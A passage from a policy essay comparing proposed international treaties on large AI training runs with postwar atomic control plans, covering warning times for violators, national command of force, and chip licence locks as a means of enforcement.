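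The greatest difference may be in warning time. The table shows how long a forbidden run would take if a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s and the chips worked at half their maximum speed. For comparison, it also gives the time for the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored.

| Operations in the training run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
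| 10^22, where monitoring begins | About 15 days | About 3 minutes |
| 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty | About 4 years | Under 6 hours |
| 10^26, a hundred times the limit | About 400 years | About 23 days |

Nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce superintelligence, so these figures are not estimates of when the danger would arrive. They do show how quickly a violator could act if large data centres were left in place. Baruch worried that 12 months was too short for the Security Council to act. With AI, even a procedure that allows five days for an explanation and one for access could take longer than the violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they judged that too costly. Remote switches would suit such a short timetable much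 better than soldiers or aircraft.

### Will governments keep force in their own hands?

The postwar negotiations suggest that governments will accept reporting and inspection of AI but will keep the use of force under national command. The AI proposals fit the prediction about force well. Even Scher and colleagues, who would put research itself under international control, leave every strike to a national government. But these proposals are researchers' guesses about what states might tolerate. The treaties that states themselves have made on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are better evidence, and none of them created an international force.

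The first half of the prediction is more doubtful. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' secrets, and AI companies have very valuable secrets. Russia's conduct since 2022 shows that a government can accept inspection for years and then end it over an unrelated war. Reporting and inspection may be easier to obtain than an international army, but governments cannot be relied on to agree to them.

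The best argument against the prediction is that coercion may no longer require force. Scher and colleagues describe a system in which new chips would work only while several countries kept renewing their licences. If one country broke the treaty, the others could stop renewing the licences for its chips. No parliament would have to send troops, and the violator could not veto the penalty, because it would take effect through the others' inaction. Governments would have given up control of an instrument of coercion without creating an army, an option the Military Staff Committee never had the chance to consider.

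It would be hard to persuade a great power to install chips that its rival can turn off. China would have a strong reason to make its own chips without the lock, and so would the United States if the positions were reversed. Older chips would also lack the lock. The scheme looks most promising against smaller countries that have to import their chips. Smaller countries were also the only ones that the Security Council's forces could have been used against.

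Supporters of control can also point out that no country has a monopoly on AI like the American atomic monopoly of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that an equal balance of nuclear and conventional power would have made an atomic bargain easier to find. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union then were in atomic weapons, and neither would have to hand over a finished superintelligence. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. They doubt that Washington and Beijing yet share a similar view of AI. Near equality may also make each government more afraid that a small violation by the other would put its rival ahead.

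Some writers think comprehensive international control is the wrong aim. Signore Galilei (2026), in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues would concentrate on deterring rival states and keeping chips from terrorists. Others fear that an authority able to watch every large computer and interview researchers would itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that a handful of people controlling a superintelligence would have much more power than any inspector.

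The disagreement depends largely on how much damage a single violation could do. Governments live with some theft, smuggling and cyberattacks because they can limit the harm and recover from it. If AI violations are similar, partial controls and better defences are worth having even though some people will evade them. But if one successful project anywhere could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, stopping nine violators out of ten is not enough.
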